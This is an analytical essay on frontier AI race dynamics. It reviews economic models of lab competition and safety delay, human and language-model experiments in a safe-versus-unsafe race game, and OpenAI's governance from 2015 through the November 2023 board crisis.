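In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) worked through a numerical example with three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety researchers more time to learn, but it also means living longer with each dangerous model.

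Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe would occur. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). The value of a month, *V*, is how much one more month of delay would reduce *H*. A value of 1% means that *H* would fall by 0.01.

How high does *V* have to be before a lab will accept the delay? Suppose each lab will be worth $100 billion if there is no catastrophe, and the one that wins the market will be worth another $300 billion. These dollar amounts are only an illustration, but their ratio is the one Gan assumes. With equal chances of winning, each lab expects $200 billion. A month's delay costs it money in two ways:

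- The money arrives later. At Gan's discount rate *r* of 0.25% a month, this costs $0.5 billion.
- Rivals get a head start. Gan assumes that each month's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by exp(*κ*), with *κ* = 0.075, so a year's lead multiplies them by about 2.5. Falling a month behind lowers the lab's chance of the prize by about 1.67 percentage points, which costs $5 billion, or 2.5% of what it expects.

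The lab will therefore delay only if doing so reduces *H* by at least 2.75%. But it can slow only its own research, which produces a third of the industry's hazard, so its delay achieves only a third of *V*. The lab will therefore delay only if *V* is at least 8.25%.

In general, let *N* be the number of labs and *π* the prize's share of the industry's total value, here $300 billion out of $600 billion, or 0.5. The loss of winning chances costs a lab *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* of its expected value. It accepts the delay if

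*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*,

and multiplying both sides by *N* gives

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

With three labs, the total is about 8.3%, of which *Nr* is 0.75% and the other 7.5% comes from the contest for the prize. Of the 0.75%, 0.25% is ordinary impatience. The other 0.50% arises because a lab's caution also protects its rivals, who contribute nothing to it. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

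A common rule would make all three labs delay together. Their chances of winning would stay the same, so each would lose only the $0.5 billion from waiting, and the delay would achieve the whole of *V*. They would accept it if *V* were at least 0.25%, a threshold 33 times lower. Gan's results show how much difference this could make:

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
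|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs race | 95%, the maximum | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In this model, making labs do more safety work is a poor substitute for slowing them down. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept the same pace, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would speed up, because a month's delay would then prevent less harm, and the chance would fall only to 66%. If every lab had to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of a catastrophe would be 54% if the labs raced and 4% under a common rule with the same share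 for safety. Gan therefore expects safety audits that don't limit speed, such as those in the White House Accord of September 2026, to lower the risk without slowing the race.

### How much of this depends on the inputs

Gan's figures are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research and chose the value of *κ* that produces this share. At that pace *V* is 8.3%. Impatience and the hazard externality account for only 0.75%, so the contest had to account for the remaining 7.5%. That 7.5% is inferred from the assumed pace, and nobody has measured how much labs actually fear losing their place.

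The results depend heavily on the assumed risk. If the chance of a catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the threshold for accepting a month's delay falls from 8.3% to 1.7%, and a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the chance is below about 12%, impatience and the hazard externality alone would make labs go faster than the assumed pace, so the contest is no longer needed to explain it. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10%, though the risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

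It is also hard to say how much of the danger comes from the contest, because the answer depends on which cause is removed first. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, and removing the hazard externality as well brings it to 6%. The contest then seems to explain 91% of the difference between racing and a common rule. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the chance falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest then brings it to 6%, so the contest explains only 39% of the difference. The order matters because the two causes multiply. When a lab counts only a third of the hazard, every reason to hurry becomes three times as strong. The contest's average share over both orders is 65%, but at the lower risk level it is 44%, which makes the hazard externality the larger cause.

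The effect of having more labs is less sensitive to the assumptions. The main version of Gan's model assumes that total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each additional lab instead adds its own hazard, labs may slow down when a new rival enters, but total risk still rises with each added lab, at least in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five labs.

### When labs can watch and respond

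The labs in Gan's model choose a pace once and keep to it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, anywhere between a complete pause (0) and full speed (1). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger until the more advanced firm goes beyond what safety knowledge can handle. After that, a disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible, and it usually becomes more likely as the firm gets further ahead of safety knowledge. "Pacing" here means advancing at the same speed as safety knowledge.

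A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a rate *β* with its rival's. If both firms race instead of pacing, each advances faster by 1 − *g*, and their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If only one firm slows down, it loses more, because its rival's progress continues to hurt it. It gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α*. Comparing these two amounts with the hazard from racing gives three cases:

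| Hazard from racing | What the firms can be expected to do |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Race. Lasting cooperation from a level start is impossible |
| Between the two amounts | Either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pace, unless they are already too far ahead of safety. Racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium |

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples of the middle case, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5. The two amounts are then 0.5 and 1.0, and the hazard, 0.9, lies between them. Two firms that start level would each earn 0.40 per unit of current profit if both paced forever and about 0.345 if both raced, so both would prefer to pace. But if one firm has a small lead and its rival will race regardless, the leader gets 0.3396 by waiting for the rival to catch up before racing again, slightly less than the 0.3448 it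 gets by racing at once. Slowing down therefore makes sense for the leader only if it expects the rival to slow down too.

If the firms start out already far beyond what is safe, they do better to keep racing, because waiting for safety knowledge to catch up takes too long and is itself too dangerous. An agreement to pace may therefore become harder to reach the longer labs put it off.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh considered firms that see each other's models only after a delay, when the models are released. A firm could then race in secret during the delay and build a lead of (1 − *g*) times the delay's length before its rival noticed. In the middle case, if the hazard also never exceeds (1 − *g*)*α* however far the firms race, pacing breaks down when the delay exceeds a certain length. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators,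 such as the non-profit METR, follow their internal research.

This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that knowledge of rivals increases the danger. In their model, teams choose a safety level only once, so a team that learns of a close rival can only cut its own safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can respond when the other speeds up, so a firm that knows its rival will notice has a reason to hold back. Real labs often change their plans, which makes the later model more realistic here, but only if labs would slow down when they see a rival slow down.

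Gan shows that if all labs published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the pace a common rule would set, because none could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use what they publish.

The models also differ on whether greater danger makes labs more careful. It does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that it has no effect on when labs deploy. In the 2025 model, a catastrophe lowers every lab's payoff whichever lab causes it, so it cancels out when a lab compares deploying first with letting a rival deploy first. Which result applies depends on whether a lab can reduce the total risk by waiting, or can only change which lab's AI causes the harm.

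### When customers reward safety

In all of these models, a lab gains customers or influence by being fast. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers firms that gain by being safe. For example, several travel agencies might use a chatbot built on the same company's AI model. If an agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. The agencies and the AI company can both pay for extra safety training.

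Tsoy found that competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. With three agencies selling moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), 40% of what an agency gains by reducing accidents comes at its rivals' expense. In Gan's model, labs overinvest in speed for much the same reason. Competition pushes firms to do too much of whatever wins business from rivals, which can be safety if customers notice and care about it. This matches the evidence from hospitals and garages.

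The company that supplies the AI model may still spend too little on safety. Its safety work benefits every agency, but it bargains with each one separately and recovers only part of that benefit. Tougher competition between agencies can also reduce total safety spending by leaving them with less profit to spend. Tsoy excluded catastrophic risks and mostly considered a single AI supplier, so the results don't show whether rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic makes either of them safer.

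Being first is not always an advantage either. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found that firms deploy AI too early if the first to enter gains a lasting advantage, particularly when their technologies are similar. But if firms can learn from others' mistakes, each may wait for someone else to go first. A lab that expects to copy a rival's model cheaply within months has less reason to race than the labs in Gan's model.

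### Can one lab slow the others?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach the most optimistic conclusion. According to UChicago Harris, if one firm convincingly commits to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. The commitment has to be believable because rivals would have no reason to slow down if the firm could quietly speed up again.

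Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss commitments, but their model also suggests that restraint can help. A leader with maximum enmity and a lead of 0.3 normally chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it publicly and irrevocably commits to full safety instead, the follower can win with any safety level below 0.7 and has no reason to go much lower. The chance of disaster then falls from 70% to about 30%. But the leader loses the race, so a lab that cares only about winning would never make the commitment.

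Gan finds a smaller benefit. If one of the three labs slows to the pace a common rule would set, the other two reduce their research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it applied to all three. Most of the improvement comes from almost eliminating one of the three sources of danger, which would have lowered the chance to about 61% even if the other two labs had carried on as before.

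When one lab holds back a little, its rivals might speed up. They become more likely to win, which gives them more to lose in a catastrophe but can also make each extra month of speed more valuable to them. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab would be worth without it, where *N* is the number of labs. This is always true with two labs, but the prize must be more than 3 times that value with three labs and more than 15 times with five. In Gan's example the prize is exactly at this threshold, so a small act of restraint has no effect on rivals, although a large one does slow them.

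In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the outcome depends on how labs expect their rivals to act. When the hazard is in the middle range, slowing down can lead to lasting safety if the rival will respond by being cautious too. If the rival will race regardless, the leader loses part of its lead and gains only a short period of safety. When the hazard is high enough, slowing down for a while is worthwhile even against a rival that never stops racing.

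In all of these models, one lab's restraint lowers the risk under at least some conditions, so the results conflict less than they seem to. The models differ on whether rivals also show restraint and whether the cautious lab ends up worse off. Both depend on how large the prize is, how many labs there are, and whether rivals can see and believe the restraint. Nobody has good estimates of the size of the prize, and labs' commitments could affect how visible and credible their restraint is.

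### Labs that care about outsiders

In the models described so far, each lab counts the profits it would lose in a catastrophe but not the deaths of other people. Even Gan's common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff rather than public welfare. A lab with a mission to benefit humanity should also count the public's losses, so its governance could change the result. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took some account of society's losses.

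The formulas in the model of Armstrong and colleagues show roughly how concern for outsiders would change a team's behavior. Suppose a team has a stake of 1 in its own success and also places a value *h* on outsiders' survival. Losing to a rival still lowers its payoff by *e*, but a disaster now lowers it by 1 + *h*, so the team behaves as if its enmity were *e*/(1 + *h*). If all five teams in the earlier table valued outsiders' safety as much as their own success, their effective enmity would halve. In the case where no team knows any team's capability, including its own, this would lower the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

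Gan's model gives a similar result. Suppose each of the three labs expects $200 billion for itself and also values the safety of outsiders at $200 billion, discounted at the same rate. The $5 billion it risks by waiting a month is then 1.25% of what it cares about, instead of 2.5%. This is equivalent to halving *π* to 0.25, and it lowers the threshold for accepting a delay from 8.3% to 4.5%. For a *π* of 0.25, Gan calculates that the labs devote about 8% of their computing power to research and that the chance of a catastrophe is 49%.

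These improvements require every lab to change. If only one lab is public-spirited, the effect depends on whether it is ahead or behind. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead and *e* is the follower's enmity, because the follower decides whether to undercut. A public-spirited leader with a selfish rival close behind is therefore no safer than a selfish leader would be. A public-spirited follower allows even a selfish leader to be safer. If the follower's enmity is 0.5 instead of 1, a leader with a lead of 0.3 can double its safety level from 0.3 to 0.6.

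A public-spirited leader can still commit to full safety, which a selfish one wouldn't do. It would then lose the race but reduce the chance of disaster from 70% to 30%. Winning at a safety level of 0.3 is worth 0.3 × (1 + *h*) to it, where *h* is the value it places on outsiders' safety relative to its own gain from success. Losing to a rival with a safety level of 0.7 is worth 0.7 × *h*, so it prefers to lose if *h* is above 0.75.

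Concern for outsiders doesn't always lead to restraint. If a lab thinks outsiders would suffer as much from a rival's model as from its own, their suffering cancels out of its decision about timing, as the risk of ruin does in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Legal liability wouldn't cancel out, because only the lab that caused the harm would pay. A lab might also believe that a rival's victory would be bad for humanity even without an accident, perhaps because the rival would misuse its power. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues, that belief raises the lab's enmity, so sincere commitment to its mission could make the lab race harder.

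The value of *h* in these calculations must also be that of the people who set the lab's pace. Paying them in shares raises their own stake and so lowers *h*. A public-spirited board can slow rival labs only if those labs believe the board will stay in control and keep its promise when investors object. A lab that can rewrite its safety policy whenever it falls behind has not made the kind of commitment Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues mean.

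## Experiments in which people and AI models play a race

Mathematical models of a race usually assume that every lab works out its best move and makes it, but real people may be more cautious or more reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid pairs of strangers to play a simplified race online to find out how people behave. Each player ran a company and chose between safe and fast development.

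### The rules of the game

In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe without knowing what the other will do. Safe moves a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps. Each choice also earns experimental currency units (ECUs), worth two pence each:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

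The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20% chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average and nobody knows which will be the last. The player with more steps at the end wins 100 ECUs, or the two split the prize if they tie.

Winners and tied players may suffer a setback that wipes out everything they earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Losers face no setback and keep what they earned in the rounds.

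Suppose Ana and Ben play the 60% version, and the race ends after five rounds:

| Round | Ana | Ben | Ana earns | Ben earns | Steps so far (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.5, 2 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 | 4, 3.5 |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 5, 4.5 |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 6, 5.5 |

Ana wins by half a step and has 107.4 ECUs, including the prize. She chose Unsafe in two of the five rounds, so her chance of a setback is 40% of 60%, or 24%, and her expected earnings are about 82 ECUs. Ben keeps 5.6 ECUs. If Ana had chosen Safe in round 2 and nothing else had changed, the two would have tied, and her expected earnings would have been only about 49 ECUs.

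Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 ECUs each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 each in the 10% version, but only 27 in the 60% version and 7 in the 90% version. In the two riskier versions, players do better if both stay safe, but each can gain a lot by getting half a step ahead.

### How people played

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research, and 340 of them finished. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. Players chose Unsafe 58% of the time.

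The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both versions (*p* = 1 after correction for multiple comparisons). They also expected people's general appetite for risk to predict who would choose Unsafe. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 ECUs to a coin flip between 2 and 70, but these picks did not significantly predict who would choose Unsafe (*p* = 0.15).

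Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version after seeing how people played the other two. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in it, more often than in either of the riskier versions, and both differences are statistically significant in a simple comparison. But they ran this version later, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The differences are no longer significant once the regressions adjust for nationality and other characteristics.

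The paper's title comes from exploratory findings, which are patterns the researchers looked for after their predictions had failed. The coefficients below are changes in the log-odds of choosing Unsafe, so a positive number means more Unsafe play. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

| Predictor | Simple model | Effects may depend on both players' last choices | Same, plus the player's first choice |
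|---|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe in the last round | 0.863 (*p* < 0.001) | 0.640 (*p* = 0.001) | 0.607 (*p* = 0.002) |
| Each step further ahead | 0.106 (*p* < 0.1) | −0.238 (*p* = 0.113) | −0.296 (*p* = 0.048) |
| Extra effect of each step ahead if the player's own last choice was Unsafe | not included | 0.448 (*p* = 0.016) | 0.466 (*p* = 0.011) |

The rival's last choice is the steadier predictor. Its coefficient of 0.607 would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. Even this coefficient falls to 0.282 (*p* = 0.057) in the type of analysis that the researchers preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline. The drop may occur because some pairs play Unsafe more throughout.

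The evidence that players choose Unsafe more often when they fall behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the simple model, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything. In the fullest model, each extra step of lead lowers the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%, but only when both players chose Safe in the last round. If the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the coefficients add up to +0.17, so a bigger lead goes with more Unsafe play.

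The rules also give trailing players a reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. Unsafe always earns 1.4 ECUs more per round than Safe, and losers face no setback, so a player who expects to lose can take the extra money at no risk. In the 90% version, a player can even earn more by staying behind. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player who does the same ties and can expect about 7 ECUs, while one who chooses Safe in the first round and Unsafe afterward loses the race but can expect about 17. Unlike a losing player, a lab that is behind in the real race isn't protected from a setback if its model causes a disaster.

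The biggest limitation is that every pair competed for the same prize under the same rules, except for the maximum risk, and nobody played without a rival. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to each other within a race, but can't show that competition makes them choose Unsafe. People playing alone might have chosen it just as often for the extra ECUs.

The players were also individuals who stood to earn a bonus of at most £5. They had no board, investors or staff, and a setback hurt nobody else. Their behaviour is still relevant to whether rivals respond to restraint, which the mathematical models leave open. Players were more likely to choose Safe after their rival had done so, which is mildly encouraging. But each player's choices depend on the whole history of the race, so Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating the link as causal.

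### AI models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had AI language models play the game and extended it to races of up to five players.

The team first checked whether a model could follow the game at all. They collected 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with downloadable weights:

| Task | Correct answers |
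|---|---|
| Find the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Work out the final result | 53% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37% |
| Update the state after new choices | 22% |
| Calculate expected earnings | 17% |

Qwen could reproduce the rules but often failed to keep track of the race. Its choices also depended on the story around the game and the letters used to label the moves, both of which a player who understood the game would have ignored. The researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. When P stood for Safe, changing the story shifted the rate of Unsafe play by up to 34 percentage points, but it made no difference when Q stood for Safe.

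Pham and colleagues then compared seven newer commercial models with the human players. They report the full comprehension test only for Qwen, so it is unknown whether the newer models understand the game much better than Qwen does. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, at 54%, but its sequences of choices differed from people's. People's play was also more varied than any single model's.

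When the researchers changed their description of the company's executive from the most cautious of six levels to the most risk-seeking, Unsafe play rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. Among people, measured appetite for risk had almost no relationship with Unsafe play. Results from a simulated lab may therefore reflect the prompt more than how a real executive would behave under pressure.

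Only the two small OpenAI models played the larger races in the group-size comparison, each against copies of itself:

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% Unsafe | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% Unsafe | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as the number of players grew. This is weak evidence against the mathematical models in which more labs increase the danger, because adding players also changed the payoffs and made the prompts longer. If everyone chooses Safe, each player earns 1 ECU a round in a two-player race, earns nothing in a four-player race, and loses 0.2 ECU a round in a five-player race. Some of the differences could also be noise, since there were only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level.

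A player's position had no consistent effect either. Without a description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. With a risk-seeking description, the figures were 63% and 50%. Pham and colleagues think the reversal probably happened because Unsafe moves a company faster, so the copies that choose it most often tend to end up in the lead. The effect of position is hard to interpret in the human experiment for the same reason.

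### Role-play with teams

Role-play exercises are less controlled, but they let small teams argue about what to do and make promises to each other. The best documented is Intelligence Rising. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the game based on 43 sessions played between 2020 and 2024.

Players usually form four teams, two of them governments and two technology companies. In each turn, every team divides its research effort between branches of a "technology tree" and chooses up to two policies it has invented, such as a treaty or a cyberattack. Teams commit to their moves before seeing anyone else's and can keep some moves secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, taking into account each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power. Each team has its own victory conditions, but in some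 outcomes everyone loses. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

The designers' main finding about companies, as quoted by Axios, is that a race usually develops in the game, with firms "emphasizing safety to governments but often deprioritizing it internally". Governments that fall behind sometimes turn to military action to stop the leader from deploying its most advanced AI.

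The race is partly a product of the game's design, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain makes companies race ahead unless governments act early. The findings are the reflections of three facilitators who had helped create the game, and facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. In at least 25 games, most players were working in or training for AI development or governance, so they may have acted out their existing beliefs about technology companies.

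The gap between what companies promised and what they did is harder to attribute to the games' rules, because the teams chose their own policies. It suggests that people who play executives readily see the appeal of promising more safety than they deliver. But the teams had no independent directors or trustees, so the games don't show whether having them would have narrowed the gap.

### An experiment that would test governance

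A modified version of Fernández Domingos and Han's game could test both competition and governance. To isolate the effect of competition, researchers could randomly assign some companies to a version without a race, in which each company gets 50 ECUs at the end regardless of its progress and always faces the setback risk. If the maximum risk is 60%, the game lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe, choosing Unsafe once in this version would lower a company's expected earnings from 59 ECUs to about 56. In the original race, it would raise them from 59 to about 103, because the company would win outright instead of tying.

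An experiment could test governance by giving each company a manager, who proposes a move and is paid from the winnings, and a director, who can veto an Unsafe move by changing it to Safe. Some directors would receive a fixed fee and others a share of the winnings. If those on a fixed fee used the veto more, this would support Glaeser and Shleifer's idea that people cut fewer corners when they can't keep the money saved. Some versions could also let the manager replace the director, since a veto may achieve little if the director is easy to remove.

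The experiment should also vary who bears the loss. In some versions, a setback would take money from bystanders, participants who have no say in the race. A director paid a fixed fee would then have no financial reason to prefer either move, so the number of vetoes would show how much directors care about bystanders.

The most useful experiment would test whether a veto reduces Unsafe play as much when companies are racing as when they are not. That would take a large sample. The 10% and 60% versions of the original game differed by eight percentage points, or about a third of a standard deviation. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size in the veto's effect, researchers would need roughly 270 companies in each of four groups, or 1,080 in total, and more if rivals' choices are closely linked. They could also tell only some rivals about the veto. If those rivals chose Safe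 more often, that would support what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict, that a believable commitment by one firm slows the others.

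## OpenAI under its non-profit board, 2015 to 2023

Unlike the players in these experiments, OpenAI's executives had a board that could overrule them. In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who got his job back within five days. Much of the evidence about the episode and the eight years before it comes from *Musk v. Altman*, co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The trial, in April and May 2026, made private emails public, and former directors testified under oath.

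### A counterweight to Google

OpenAI's founders wanted both to make AI safe and to beat Google, which already owned DeepMind, then the leading lab. Altman told Musk by email in May 2015 that nothing was likely to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. In the same exchange, now in the Tech Emails archive of court exhibits, he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". According to Fortune (2026), Musk traced OpenAI's history to a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who he says called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly favours his own species.

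To limit conflicts of interest, Altman first proposed paying researchers partly in shares of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, so that their wealth wouldn't depend on what they built. In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, they would have had little to gain from cutting corners. He also planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity.

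Competition for staff began immediately. On the day OpenAI launched, in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's researchers. The founders raised salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 the next day.

Paying for computing was a bigger problem. The founders had announced $1 billion in pledges. Musk had pushed for that figure so that OpenAI wouldn't look hopeless beside Google and Facebook. But according to OpenAI, he gave less than $45 million and the other donors together gave more than $90 million (Fortune, 2024). Andrej Karpathy, then at Tesla, estimated in an email that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016 alone, not counting computing.

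In 2017 the founders discussed setting up a for-profit company. Musk wanted most of the shares and initial control. Co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever objected that this could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and Musk broke off the talks. He left the board in February 2018. The founders disagreed more about who would control a for-profit company than about whether OpenAI needed one.

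### The promise to stand aside

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter that stated its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". OpenAI warned of a race that left too little time for safety precautions, and promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

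In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a lab that sincerely made this promise would have no enmity towards a rival it trusted, so it would have no reason to cut safety to beat that rival. But OpenAI would decide which rivals to trust, and its founders had created it because they distrusted the leader. They also wrote in the Charter that OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, which committed it to keeping up with the race until a trusted rival was close to success.

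It is unclear whether the Charter's promise to step aside still stands. Altman (2026) left it out of *Our principles*, and Desmarais (2026) concluded in *OpenAI just changed its principles* that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But Altman didn't say that the new principles replace the Charter, and he expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with other AGI projects on serious safety problems before going further. A rival deciding whether to slow down could hardly rely on such an uncertain promise.

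### Investors with a limit on their returns

OpenAI set up its capped-profit company in March 2019. OpenAI (2019) said that it would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, supercomputers and staff, and that no existing legal form let it raise that much while still serving its mission. Investors and employees could now earn capped returns. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set a lower one for later investors.

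The board kept control of the new company, and its founders added several protections:

- Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake.
- Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the company.
- Only directors without stakes could vote where the mission and investors' interests might conflict, including on payouts.

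Altman described a more drastic power in a 2022 text to Musk: the board could cancel all equity if safety required it.

OpenAI also presented the cap as a safety measure, arguing in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that limited returns would reduce its incentive to chase unlimited profit by deploying something catastrophically dangerous. This makes sense for the enormous profits AGI might bring, which the cap would limit, but the cap does much less to discourage an ordinary rush to market. An early investor whose stake had grown tenfold would still keep every extra dollar until it had grown a hundredfold.

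The new company also gave employees a stake in OpenAI itself, so their wealth now depended on what they built. Altman had tried to avoid this in 2015. By the time of the trial between Musk and OpenAI, Brockman's stake was worth about $30 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

### Five days in November

By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The three outside members were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, and the entrepreneurs Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. No investor had a vote, but the outside members needed at least one insider to form a majority.

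Sutskever's support gave the three outside directors a majority on the board. On Friday 17 November 2023, the four of them fired Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Brockman resigned that day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

Altman's supporters spent the weekend trying to bring him back. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports McCauley's testimony that directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Sutskever told the court he was "not excited" about the merger. OpenAI's Charter had raised the possibility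 of joining forces with a safety-minded rival, but only once AGI was near.

On Sunday night the directors chose a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group, and it was ready to take their colleagues too. On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned.

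Employees had a financial reason to sign. They were about to sell some of their shares, in a deal that eventually went through in February 2024, and those shares would be worth little if OpenAI fell apart. But Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she had signed because she feared everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

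Sutskever signed as well. He said he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Late on Tuesday, the two sides reached a deal under which Altman returned as chief executive, though not at first as a director. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined. Campbell worried that the new directors had less experience of safety than the old ones.

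Nobody overrode the board's legal powers at any point. As Altman explained in court, according to California Insider, the outgoing board fired him, rehired him and appointed its own successors. It used its powers to give way because other people controlled things OpenAI couldn't do without:

| Party | Source of power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The four directors | The legal right to fire Altman and choose the board | They needed managers for information and staff to run the lab |
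| Altman and Brockman | The loyalty of staff | They had no legal right to keep their jobs |
| Employees | They could leave together | They risked losing the value of their shares |
| Microsoft | Money, computing power and jobs for OpenAI's staff | It had no vote on the board |
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | They could take a charity's directors to court | A legal case takes far longer than five days |
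| The public, whom the charity existed to benefit | None | |

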